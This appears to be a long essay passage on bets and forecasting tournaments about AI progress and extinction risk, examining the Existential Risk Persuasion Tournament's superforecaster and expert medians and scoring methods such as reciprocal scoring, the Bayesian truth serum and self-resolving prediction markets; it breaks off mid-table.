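A badly chosen threshold can settle a bet without testing the argument behind it. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum staked $5,000 to win $25,000 if the AI market crashed by the end of 2026, odds that imply a 16.67% probability of a crash. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* defines a crash as at least two of three revenue figures falling below these thresholds: $1.6 billion a year for OpenAI, $400 million a year for Anthropic and $8.5 billion in any quarter for Nvidia's data-centre business.

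A commenter on the same post later concluded that it was "literally impossible" for this to happen, because both AI companies had already passed their thresholds. Another commenter still thought a crash fairly likely, but said that most customers might keep paying for subscriptions even if investment slumped across the industry. A contract that measures sales is therefore the wrong bet for someone who expects investors to lose faith in AI, and few people would say that losing it showed the bettor was wrong about investors.

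Other bettors let someone they trust decide the outcome. Litt, who objected to the proof task, is the judge of a $1,000 bet between Michael Druggan and another X user on whether AI will have produced any interesting mathematical research by the end of 2030. This avoids the problem Barnett had, since nobody needs to guess in advance which test will turn out to be easy. But "interesting" has no fixed meaning, and a mathematician's sense of it could shift as AI papers become common.

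Litt also has a bet with Besiroglu, who wagered in 2025 that within five years AI will be able to write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, for no more than $100,000 each. In 2022, Besiroglu had staked money against AI scoring 90% on school competition problems by 2026. That is a big change of position, but he described the new bet as having "3:1 odds in my favor". If he meant that Litt risks three dollars for each of his, as the phrase meant in his 2022 offer, he needs only a 25% chance of being right to break even.

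## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its gap between superforecasters and experts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked 169 people for exact probabilities on 59 questions, including the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran it from June to October 2022. Each of the bets above involved only a few people and one question, and the odds gave only an upper or lower bound on each bettor's probability.

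Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, three of the people behind the XPT, had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find near-term events that stand in for the long-run outcome. So the XPT also paid participants to explain their forecasts and persuade each other. In *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander describes the plan as bringing together subject experts and skilled forecasters, who should then converge on good predictions. The two groups did not converge.

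### Who took part, and how

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some accounts reverse the two numbers, including the one Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, but her own tables list 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.

The superforecasters had earned the label in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments. To find experts, the institute approached university departments, company laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Two analysts sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 80 experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate, and the other 15 studied long-run risks to humanity in general.

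The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants forecast alone and wrote down their reasons.
2. They joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, compared forecasts and revised them.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, which argued the questions again.
4. Each mixed team read another team's summary of the arguments, and its members made their final forecasts.

Nearly all the discussion took place in written comment threads. The organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to try more. The main list of questions omitted biological catastrophe because the funders worried that discussing it might spread dangerous information. The institute asked about it in a separate survey afterwards.

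Participants could win money for accurate forecasts on questions that would resolve within a few years and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. For the distant questions, the institute rewarded them for predicting what other participants would say. One participant also mentions money "for just keeping at it".

### What a participant put at stake

The main burden on participants was time. One participant found a note recording that a single early forecast about pandemics had taken about 90 minutes. At that pace, 15 questions would take more than 22 hours, not counting time spent reading other people's arguments. Many people decided it wasn't worth it. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) points out that 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out.

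Those hours don't meet Spence's separating condition. A participant who was terrified of AI and one who thought the danger was nonsense would have spent the same time on the tournament, and either could have entered 0.1% or 30% just as easily. Finishing it shows that a person cared about the questions, liked forecasting or wanted the payment, but not that they believed the number they entered.

Participants in the 2022 tournament could not lose money; at worst, they missed a prize. Their reputations were fairly safe too. One participant recalls his team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and although some people later wrote about the tournament under their own names, nobody had to. Bettors like Caplan and Colbourn, by contrast, put their names to their claims and have to pay if they are wrong.

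On the other hand, anonymity removes most of the reward for pretending. In the earlier break-even formula, *R* was the value to the bettor of being seen to bet, and the equivalent for a username in a private thread is close to zero. Someone who tells a television audience that AI is a fantasy, or that it will kill us all, may gain followers, but XPT participants had no such audience. Their forecasts are probably sincere because they had little to gain from lying, though they faced no penalty for it. Alexander takes much the same view, saying that at some point you have to trust reasonable people with good records to give their honest impressions.

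Some social pressure remained inside the teams. One participant, who says he put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others saw the philosopher Toby Ord's published estimate of 10% as the "doomer" position and didn't want to look crazier than that. If he is right, some worried participants lowered their forecasts even though few people were watching.

### The medians

The XPT counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed at least 10% of humanity within five years, and as extinction if it cut the population below 5,000. The threshold for a catastrophe is very high. Alexander notes that the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of the people then alive, but over decades, so they might not qualify.

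These are the median forecasts for 2100, which Hadshar and the institute's announcement report:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Which experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | All fields |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | All fields |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% | 30 AI experts |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 29 AI experts |

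People often confuse the estimates for extinction from AI with those for extinction from any cause. Even Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave the AI figures as 6% and 1% at one point in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Those figures are for any cause, and the 6% comes from experts in every field, including those who study climate or nuclear weapons.

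The relative gap was widest for the near future. The AI experts' median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2030 was 0.02%, 200 times the superforecasters' 0.0001% (one in a million). The experts' median was about 37 times as high for 2050 (1.1% against 0.03%) and about 8 times as high for 2100. Part of the disagreement is therefore about when the danger would arrive, although an eightfold difference by 2100 is still large.

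Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, almost twice their figure for AI. But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38% compared with 0.074%).

The two groups also agreed more about what to do than about the odds. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 and 100 new researchers among different risks, both gave AI the largest share of each. They also divided an imaginary $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. AI again came first, except in the superforecasters' final answers, which put nuclear weapons first. The money was hypothetical, so the answers weren't costly signals. Still, they suggest that a person who puts AI extinction at a fraction of a percent can sincerely want more work on it.

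### The spread inside each group

The medians for superforecasters and experts don't show how much members of each group disagreed. A commenter on the institute's announcement noticed that the 95% confidence intervals for extinction from any cause were quite narrow, with the upper end only two to five times the lower end, depending on the group. But those intervals describe how precisely the institute had measured the typical member's forecast, and they indicate little about how far apart the members were.

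In the first stage, the superforecasters' forecasts for extinction from AI by 2030 ranged from exactly zero to 21.9%. The highest was more than 200,000 times the group's median, and the lowest implied complete certainty, which no careful forecaster should claim. The institute reports medians partly because a few answers like these would dominate an average. If 87 superforecasters had said one in a million and one had said 21.9%, the average would be about 0.25%, or 2,500 times the median, and neither figure would describe the group well.

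The experts were divided too. Hadshar separates out the fifth of each group who best predicted other participants' forecasts. Among the AI experts, these five people gave a median probability of AI extinction by 2100 of 0.24%, against 3% for the AI experts as a whole. That difference is more than twelvefold, larger than the eightfold gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters, and the five experts' median was below the superforecasters'. Five people are a small sample, but the 3% figure is only a median, and some AI experts gave much lower estimates while half gave higher ones.

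### Four months of argument

Discussion did very little to narrow the gap between the two groups' forecasts. When it ended, the AI experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

According to the institute's announcement, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite monetary incentives to persuade others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the later journal article by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. The institute followed up with a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed the public conversation about AI, and Alexander says that they mostly stood by their forecasts.

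Superforecasters and experts did not settle their disagreement by talking, even though they were sincere and had a reason to be accurate. We therefore can't treat either group's median as the considered verdict of both.

### Who the experts were

The best-supported explanation of the experts' higher figures is probably that worried people were more likely to sign up. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members treat AI risk as a top priority. The institute cautions that its experts don't represent their fields.

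The effect would be largest if every expert who had been to a meetup gave a higher figure than every expert who hadn't. Only about 14% of the non-attenders would then have given a figure above the median for all the experts, and we could learn almost nothing from the 6% about experts outside the movement. The truth is surely less extreme, and the 42% covers all 80 experts, not just those in AI.

The reader who pointed out the dropout rates also proposes a second selection effect. Superforecasters already think of themselves as people who enter forecasting tournaments, but a tournament is an odd way for a working scientist to spend four months. The experts who accepted and stayed may therefore be more open than their peers to unusual ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. He suggests testing this by giving participants personality questionnaires and recruiting a third group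 of equally busy academics from unrelated fields. Until someone runs these tests, the explanation is a plausible guess.

Selection also shaped the superforecaster group. Superforecasters earned their name on questions that resolved within about two years, mostly about politics and economics. The safe answer to such questions is often that nothing dramatic will happen, so people who are good at them may have learned a habit of expecting little change that misleads them when a question is about something new. Some participants also doubted how strictly the institute had applied the label. One believes it counted him as a superforecaster when he isn't one, though this is a single recollection.

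Not all skilled forecasters give low figures. Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a very strong record, put the chance of a misaligned AI taking over by 2100 at 25%, assuming no AI catastrophe happened first. This estimate came from 13 people answering a differently worded question, so it doesn't show that the XPT's superforecasters were wrong. But it makes it hard to argue that forecasting skill by itself leads people to dismiss the danger.

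### What the superforecasters knew about AI

Critics who are more worried about AI say that the superforecasters didn't understand the subject. Their strongest support comes from Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more concerned about AI than most of the others. In the account that Alexander quotes, McCluskey says that many superforecasters saw recent progress as the same hype that had led to disappointment before, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with a man who thought it a great mystery how an AI could ever understand causes. After McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of cause and effect, the man began to think the problem might be solvable.

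McCluskey was no more impressed by the experts. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met, and he didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He saw only a small part of the tournament, so he may have missed people who had it. If he is right, the tournament was less a contest between subject knowledge and forecasting skill than the labels "expert" and "superforecaster" suggest.

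The forecasts give the ignorance theory mixed support. The groups differed little or not at all on three questions about how well AI would do on standard tests by 2030. The superforecasters also expected AI progress to continue. Their median date for advanced AI, defined as the point when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, was 2060.

In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI would be able to replace all human labour, or would bring about an equally profound change. They gave a 3.75% chance that by 2070 world output would exceed its previous peak by 15% in a single year. Both answers suggest that many of them imagined an AGI that would meet a philosopher's definition without transforming the economy. The figures also fit McCluskey's guess that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from different views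 of how powerful AI would be this century.

The same survey asked people to suppose that labour-replacing AGI did arrive by 2070. The median superforecaster then gave extinction by 2100 a 1% chance, and the median AI expert 6%. Hadshar compares these with the same groups' earlier forecasts for AI extinction, 0.225% and 2%, and concludes that the assumption more than quadrupled the superforecasters' estimate. But the survey question, as she quotes it, asked about human extinction without naming a cause, and the tournament's medians for extinction from any cause were already 1% and 6% with no assumption about AGI. The people answering weren't quite the same, and many of them may have taken the question to be about AI, so we can't say how much the assumption changed their estimates. Even supposing AGI arrived, superforecasters still thought extinction far less likely than the AI experts did,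 so doubt about whether it will be built can't be the main reason for the gap.

### Base rates and remote islands

Alexander finds that both groups in the XPT used base rates, the frequencies of similar past events, sensibly when the history was clear. He puts the historical rate of severe natural plagues at about 25% a century, which would give roughly 20% by 2100. Medicine has improved since most of those plagues, so the experts' 8% and the superforecasters' 4% both look reasonable to him. The groups also broadly agreed about global warming. They disagreed about things that had never happened, such as global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI catastrophe.

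There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so forecasters had to draw on other records. Several teams used failed predictions about AI, noting that the field had missed its forecast dates before. Some participants used technologies such as the internet, which raised economic growth less than enthusiasts had promised. McCluskey understands why someone who follows AI through the headlines would see 75 years of overstatement. He concedes that industries rarely switch from overstating their progress to understating it, though he thinks AI had done so by 2022. Past missed dates are a good reason to doubt the next date, but a much weaker reason to think that a powerful AI would be safe once built, which is the question on which superforecasters and experts differed most.

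The teams also argued at length about how hard it would be to kill everyone. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand belong to tribes that have no contact with the outside world. Another team reasoned that an AI at war with its human rivals would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than to exterminate the world's raccoons. The worried participants replied that extinction could be a side effect, for example if an AI lowered the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, or cooled the planet to suit its computers.

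This argument explains little of the gap. Dividing each group's median for AI extinction by its median for AI catastrophe gives a rough estimate of the chance it gave that a catastrophe would end in extinction. The results are similar, about 18% for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts. If the superforecasters had used the experts' 25%, their extinction figure would have risen only from 0.38% to about 0.53%, still less than a fifth of the experts' 3%. Most of the disagreement is over whether AI will kill hundreds of millions of people at all, and uncontacted tribes have no bearing on that.

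### Very small numbers

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that nobody knows how to elicit good forecasts of very unlikely events. For example, when the institute surveyed the general public, people asked for the chance of human extinction as a percentage gave a median of 5%. When the question used odds instead, with different examples, the median was about 1 in 15 million.

An effect of that size would make the tournament's figures close to meaningless if it carried over. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, thought it probably affected participants less, because most of the experts already had a considered view of the risks and superforecasters are more used to handling probabilities than the public. A sceptical reader replied that the public's answers had shifted by six orders of magnitude, so a much smaller shift among participants could still make an enormous difference.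 The institute had not run the odds version on either the experts or the superforecasters, so neither side could settle the question.

The reading list for the AI questions may also have anchored forecasts, since it included seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. But superforecasters and experts had the same list, so it could have caused a gap between them only if the experts were more easily swayed. It might better explain why the experts' AI forecasts resemble those in earlier surveys of experts.

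Some participants' answers suggest they had trouble with very small probabilities. The lowest superforecaster estimate for human extinction from AI by 2030 was exactly zero at every stage of the tournament, though this may be a tiny number rounded down. One participant also recalls people giving an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, although the chance by 2050 can't be lower.

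### Whether they really argued

The best argument that the tournament failed to test persuasion properly comes from its participants' complaints. One says he usually waited more than a week for feedback on his notes and had forgotten the question by then. He found most of the other notes hasty and hard to read, and thinks teams of three to five would have worked better. A second wanted to set up calls, because he had never changed his mind in a comment thread. Another participant says only about a third of his group joined the discussion, and one member held that humanity couldn't die out unless God decided to end the world. A fourth remembers somebody forecasting that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live.

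McCluskey thought the tournament's 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly. He would have preferred to argue about a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. By his account, the discussion ran for nearly three months but yielded very little after the first two weeks.

The Forecasting Research Institute replies that better arguments don't seem to help. It ran a follow-up in which a smaller group of worried and sceptical forecasters discussed only AI, and *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that, as in the XPT, neither side moved substantially towards the other. Karger says those participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely understood each other by the end. This is fairly strong evidence against the charge that the XPT's participants would have agreed if they had paid attention. Low-effort answers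 may still have distorted the XPT's medians, whether or not anybody was open to persuasion.

### Two outlooks

Karger and colleagues argue in the journal article that months of shared arguments should have brought the participants closer if they had been ideal reasoners. Their continued disagreement is less puzzling if they were ordinary people who looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely the longer it would be before their forecasts could be checked. In support, they report that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

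The second finding is more telling, because the organisers could check it against what the others actually said, and because the first could have an innocent explanation. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only when it is far more capable would give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. If distant deadlines let people believe what they like, that applies to sceptics too. The superforecasters didn't move towards the experts either, and they were no more likely to be embarrassed by their forecasts for 2100.

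The groups also disagreed about risks other than AI. The announcement reports that people who gave higher figures for AI also tended to give higher figures for biological and nuclear risks. It adds that the groups were closest on nuclear war, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio between their forecasts was about the same as for AI. Experts put the chance of nuclear extinction by 2100 at 0.55% and superforecasters at 0.074%, a ratio of about 7.4, compared with 7.9 for AI. Different beliefs about machine learning couldn't have produced the nuclear gap. Karger suggests that some people may see the world as more fragile than others do, or have less faith that regulators will respond well. Selection could have put more of these people among the experts than among the superforecasters.

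Participants' forecasting records have not so far helped in choosing between the two outlooks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* finds no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk.

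## Scoring forecasts of events that no one could score

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to be honest because they expect to be scored whether or not the event happens. Forecasts of human extinction can be scored only if extinction doesn't happen.

Suppose a tournament pays $100 × (1 − Brier score), and a forecaster thinks extinction is 20% likely. If humanity survives, a stated forecast of *p* earns her $100 × (1 − *p*²). If it doesn't, she earns nothing, whatever her forecast. The table compares her expected prize with the one for an ordinary event that she also thinks is 20% likely.

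| Stated forecast | Expected prize, ordinary event | Expected prize, extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (her real credence) | $84.00 | $76.80 |
| 3% | $81.11 | $79.93 |
| 0% | $80.00 | $80.00 |

On the ordinary event, honesty gains her $4 over saying zero. On extinction, it costs her $3.20.

A different formula wouldn't help. Suppose the organisers pay survivors *f*(*p*) for a forecast of *p*. A forecaster with credence *q* expects (1 − *q*) × *f*(*p*), so the same *p* maximises the expected payment whether *q* is 1% or 90%. Bettors get round the problem by paying the believer in advance, but a forecast can't be scored until the outcome is known.

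The incentive to lie is small at low probabilities. A survivor who had said 3% would earn nine cents less than one who had said zero, so a forecaster who cares at all about honesty would probably tell the truth anyway. But the rule also gives almost no reward for thinking carefully about whether the answer is 3% or 0.38%.

Catastrophes that leave survivors distort forecasts less than extinction does. Suppose a forecaster believes a catastrophe has probability *q*, and a prize would be worth a fraction *s* as much to her after it as it would be without it. Her best answer is then *qs*/(*qs* + 1 − *q*). If *s* is one half and she believes the probability is 12%, she should report about 6.4%.

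A second problem with questions about 2100 is the long wait for a result. In 2022, a $1,000 prize payable in 2100 was worth about $22 at 5% interest, and a participant who was 40 would have to live to 118 to collect it. The delay leaves forecasters little reason to work on the question, and nobody learns from the result in time to improve. It doesn't push forecasts towards zero, because it shrinks the rewards for honest and dishonest answers in the same proportion.

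Prediction markets have the same fault, since nobody could collect on a bet that everyone will die. The usual remedy is to void the market in that case, which nominally returns the traders' stakes. The Manifold question *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying* asks whether Yudkowsky will then admit that he was wrong. It counts the economy as mostly automated once advanced AI systems earn a larger share of world output than human workers do, and it resolves as N/A if every human dies within 24 months of that point.

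Suppose a trader thinks extinction has probability *d*, and that Yudkowsky would admit error with probability *a* if people survived. At a price of *c* she expects to gain (1 − *d*)(*a* − *c*), so she buys whenever *a* is above *c*. With *a* at 50% and the price at 34 cents, she should buy whether she puts extinction at 95% or 1%. The price can therefore be a sensible estimate of how likely Yudkowsky would be to admit error if people survived, but it gives no information about the probability of extinction.

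### Predicting the other team

Economists and psychologists have designed several ways to score answers without waiting for the truth. All of them compare a forecaster with other forecasters.

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues divide people with strong forecasting records into two teams that cannot communicate, and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. The prize shrinks as the squared distance from that median grows. If the median is 3%, a forecast of 4% has a squared error of 0.0001 and a forecast of 13% has a squared error of 0.01. The organisers can pay everybody the same week because the score doesn't depend on the event's outcome.

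The hope is that forecasters who can't confer will aim at the truth because they expect the others to do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as the Schelling point, the answer people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

But other answers could serve the same purpose. In the preprint's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if all three estimates match. Each can guess 0 with no effort, find 100 million with a quick search, or reach 500 million through serious modelling. Agreement on any of these numbers is stable, because nobody gains by being the only one to change. If Anna always does the serious modelling, and Bob and Charlie know that somebody will, they can win only by doing it too.

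This argument holds only if the prize is worth the effort and everyone expects serious work to lead the others to the same answer. The second condition is doubtful for AI, given how far apart the XPT's two groups remained. Under reciprocal scoring, someone who believes the probability is 20% but expects the other team's median to be 1% does best by submitting 1%.

Karger and colleagues anticipate this and say that a forecaster has no reason to allow for her colleagues' bias if she knows that they have excellent records. That is reasonable for elections and epidemics, but the two sides disagree about whether such records carry over to extinction. Karger and colleagues also say that she may as well use private information, such as an obscure article, because if each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%.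 But judgements about how an unprecedented technology will behave evidently don't spread through a team the way facts can.

They also concede that friends on opposite teams could collude, and recommend keeping the teams anonymous.

They tested the method in two studies, neither of which had been peer reviewed. In the first, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One competed for $100 prizes on Brier scores, another competed for the same prizes by trying to match a panel of superforecasters, and a control group had its prizes awarded at random.

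On the main measure (lower is better), the control group's median was −0.34, while the Brier group scored −0.53 and the reciprocal group −0.52. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group (−0.51 against −0.61). So guessing what superforecasters would say improved accuracy nearly as much as a prize for being right. However, the 17 superforecasters were the most accurate people in the study on the main measure, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the panel is wrong.

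In the second study, in August 2020, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how much each of 13 policies would change that number. The teams never communicated, yet their rankings of the policies correlated at 0.83. Later research broadly supported some of the rankings, such as the low ones for contact tracing and for bans on gatherings of more than 50. It gave much less support to the forecasters' top-ranked policy, a stay-at-home order, though the order they considered was stricter than most American versions.

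In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 forecasters who responded said that they had always reported their exact beliefs, and seven said that they sometimes hadn't. Those seven estimated that their answers differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average. These differences are small, but the forecasters largely agreed with each other, so they had little reason to misreport their beliefs.

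### The Bayesian truth serum

Someone in a minority can expect to lose money by being honest under reciprocal scoring. The psychologist Drazen Prelec designed his "Bayesian truth serum", published in 2004, to avoid that. Each person gives her own answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. Her answer then scores

log (share of people who gave it ÷ average predicted share),

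where the average is a geometric mean. A high score goes to an answer that is more common than the group predicted, even if most people rejected it.

Imagine asking 100 forecasters whether the chance of AI wiping out humanity by 2100 is above 1%. Those who think yes predict that 50% of the group will agree with them. Those who think no predict that only 20% will say yes. Each side also has a fair idea of what the other will predict. Using natural logarithms, these are the scores that each side expects:

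| Forecaster's real view | Expected score for saying yes | Expected score for saying no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.46 | −0.24 |
| No | −0.18 | +0.09 |

Both expect a higher score if they answer honestly. The worried forecaster expects half the group to say yes and the sceptics' low predictions to bring the average prediction below half, so she expects "yes" to be more common than predicted. The sceptic reasons the same way about "no". If 40 people say yes, the average prediction for "yes" is about 29%, and that answer scores +0.33, while "no" scores −0.10.

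The method depends on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. That condition probably holds for AI risk, since XPT participants who strongly believed in the risk overestimated how worried the others were. But the proof also assumes that everyone starts from the same prior belief, that people with the same opinion make the same predictions, and that the group is large. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, say these assumptions are unlikely to hold in any real data set. The incentive can also disappear in a small, well-surveyed field. If everybody has seen the last poll and predicts 40%, and 40% say yes, both answers score zero.

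Weaver and Prelec tested the method by asking people which names, brands and terms they recognised. A third of the items were made up, so claims to recognise them measured exaggeration or carelessness.

- In the first experiment, 133 people saw 72 items. The control group claimed to recognise 20% of the inventions, and the group with truth-serum payments claimed 14%. When the researchers also paid ten cents for every item a person claimed to know, the figures were 42% without the truth serum and still 14% with it.
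- In the second, 117 students saw their payment after each answer. The figures were 24% and 13%, or 55% and 16% with a bonus of 25 cents for each claim.
- In the third, 27 people received the payments with no explanation. They claimed 19% of the inventions overall, and fewer as the survey went on.

In the first experiment, the researchers told people that the scoring rewarded honesty and that an MIT professor had invented it, so some of the improvement may have come from that announcement. The decline over the course of the third experiment's survey suggests that the payments had some effect by themselves.

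Some people in the truth-serum group still claimed to know a few of the invented items. In the second experiment, 43% of them claimed to know an invented film called *Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy*, probably because there are two real *Sister Act* films and they sincerely thought they had heard of a third. Payments for honesty can't correct a sincere mistake, and Sankar accuses people who worry about AI of making a sincere mistake about it.

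Prelec and others have extended the method from finding honest answers to finding true ones. According to *Surprising Popularity*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, they suggest that the surprisingly common answer is more likely to be right. Hanson thinks the method has a big advantage over prediction markets because whoever runs the survey never has to learn the truth.

In the example above, the method would pick "yes", the minority view. But suppose the same 40 people say yes, and the believers had predicted that 60% of people would say yes, while the sceptics had predicted 35%. The average prediction is now about 43%, so "yes" is less common than predicted and the method picks "no", even though only people's guesses about each other have changed, not their views of AI. Believers who overestimate how many people agree with them would therefore make the method less likely to pick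 their answer.

### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, keep the market but replace the outcome with the last forecast. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast, and state their own. After each one, the market closes with some small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The final forecast *r* then stands in for the truth. Someone who moved the forecast from *a* to *b* earns

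*r* × log(*b*/*a*) + (1 − *r*) × log((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)).

Each forecaster gains if she moved the forecast towards the final figure. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee instead, because someone close to the end could profit by influencing those who come after her.

Suppose a forecaster raises the market's estimate of AI extinction risk from 1% to 3%, with payments scaled up by $100. She earns $1.32 if the final forecast is 3%, the median among AI experts in the XPT, and loses $1.62 if it is 0.38%, the median among superforecasters. Her pay would depend heavily on which group the last forecaster came from.

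The proof that honest forecasting is the best strategy assumes conditions that rule out that situation. The forecasters must be rational and risk-neutral, and they must share a common prior, so that they differ only in the evidence they have seen. Their evidence must be independent given the truth, and each piece must be informative but not overwhelmingly so. Under these conditions the last forecaster knows everything our forecaster knew and a good deal more, so our forecaster's best guess at the final number is her own belief.

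The common prior is a strong assumption. The design builds on a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which implies that rational people who share a prior cannot knowingly keep disagreeing, but the XPT's participants did.

The market also needs many people. The formula in the proof gives an upper bound on how far a forecaster can expect the final number to be from her own belief. To guarantee a gap of less than one percentage point, 38 people must follow her if each person's evidence points the right way 72% of the time, and 461 if it does so only 55% of the time. Even a one-point gap would be larger than the superforecasters' estimate for AI extinction.

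If everyone lazily repeats the same number, nobody after the first person earns anything from the formula, so copying is at least less attractive than forecasting honestly. This improves on the Anna, Bob and Charlie game, where three zeros won the full prize.

The 2023 paper is purely theoretical, and Srinivasan and colleagues call experimental tests the most important next step. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, calls "market" a misnomer for their design, which it considers closer to a chain of people predicting each other. It is more critical of ordinary markets that settle on their own closing price, describing them as a bubble without a fundamental value. It mentions researchers who settled a market on scientific replications this way because the replications were taking too long. The market had predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, but its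 traders had believed that the real results would determine their pay, so its accuracy is not evidence for the method.

### Why the best predictors were less worried

The XPT's organisers wanted to use these methods for more than paying people. When Karger and colleagues made the case for such a tournament in 2022, they proposed scoring people on how well they predicted each other's judgements about long-range scenarios, which explanations were insightful, and which ways of reducing risk would work. The XPT's bonuses for predicting other participants' forecasts were part of this plan, and the Forecasting Research Institute is testing whether skill at this is an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting.

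Participants gave their own view as well as these predictions of what others would say. A worried forecaster could therefore answer 20% for herself and predict 1% for the others without losing the bonus. But the bonus gave her no direct reason to think hard about her own 20%.

The institute reports that people who were better at predicting the others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The low figures from the best predictors among the AI experts fit this wider pattern.

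One explanation for the low figures is that the forecasters who gave them were wiser. To predict what dozens of other people will say about nuclear war, pandemics and AI, a forecaster has to understand their arguments, and someone who understands the arguments on both sides may well weigh them better. If so, the low figures should count for more than they do in the plain medians.

The other explanation is that they were typical. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so forecasters near the group's median will guess it well without special insight. If 60 of 100 forecasters say 0.4%, the other 40 say 3%, and everyone guesses that the median matches their own view, the 60 will be exactly right. If the group sizes were reversed, the more worried forecasters would win all the bonuses. Superforecasters outnumbered experts from the start of the XPT and dropped out much less often,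 so the median was probably closer to the sceptics' view.

It is hard to choose between these explanations. The second predicts that the believers would overestimate how worried others were, but that overestimate is also a real mistake about something they had months to observe. If the AI experts' score reflected how well they predicted fellow AI experts, their results count against the second explanation, because the winners should have been near that group's median of 3%. If the score mostly reflected how well they predicted superforecasters, the winners' 0.24% is about what we'd expect. A better test would have everyone predict the answers of a group with a worried majority, to see whether the sceptics still scored better.

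Even if the first explanation is right, these people were only better judges of the arguments circulating at the time. The COVID-19 forecasters had excellent records and agreed closely, but their median forecast for American deaths in 2021 was about 110,000. By the end of that September, the official count for the year was already just under 317,000. Reciprocal scoring rewards each team for matching the other, so two teams that make the same mistake can both receive the full reward. The death count revealed the COVID-19 mistake within a year. For extinction, a high score can show only that a forecaster agrees with skilled peers, and nobody will be able to find out that the peers were too optimistic.

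## How the 2022 forecasts have fared

By the middle of 2025, the outcomes were known for 38 of the questions that XPT participants forecast in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute scored those forecasts that September in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The 38 questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The institute counts 172 questions in the whole tournament, presumably because most of the 59 on the original list asked about several dates.

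*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that participants agreed much more about AI over the next few years than about the risk of AI catastrophe. The AI experts expected some milestones sooner than the other participants did, so the results could show which group's forecasts were more accurate.

### Four AI results

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the result that occurred. MATH and MMLU are two of the tests from Barnett and Besiroglu's bet, and QuALITY tests whether a system understands long passages of text.

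| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
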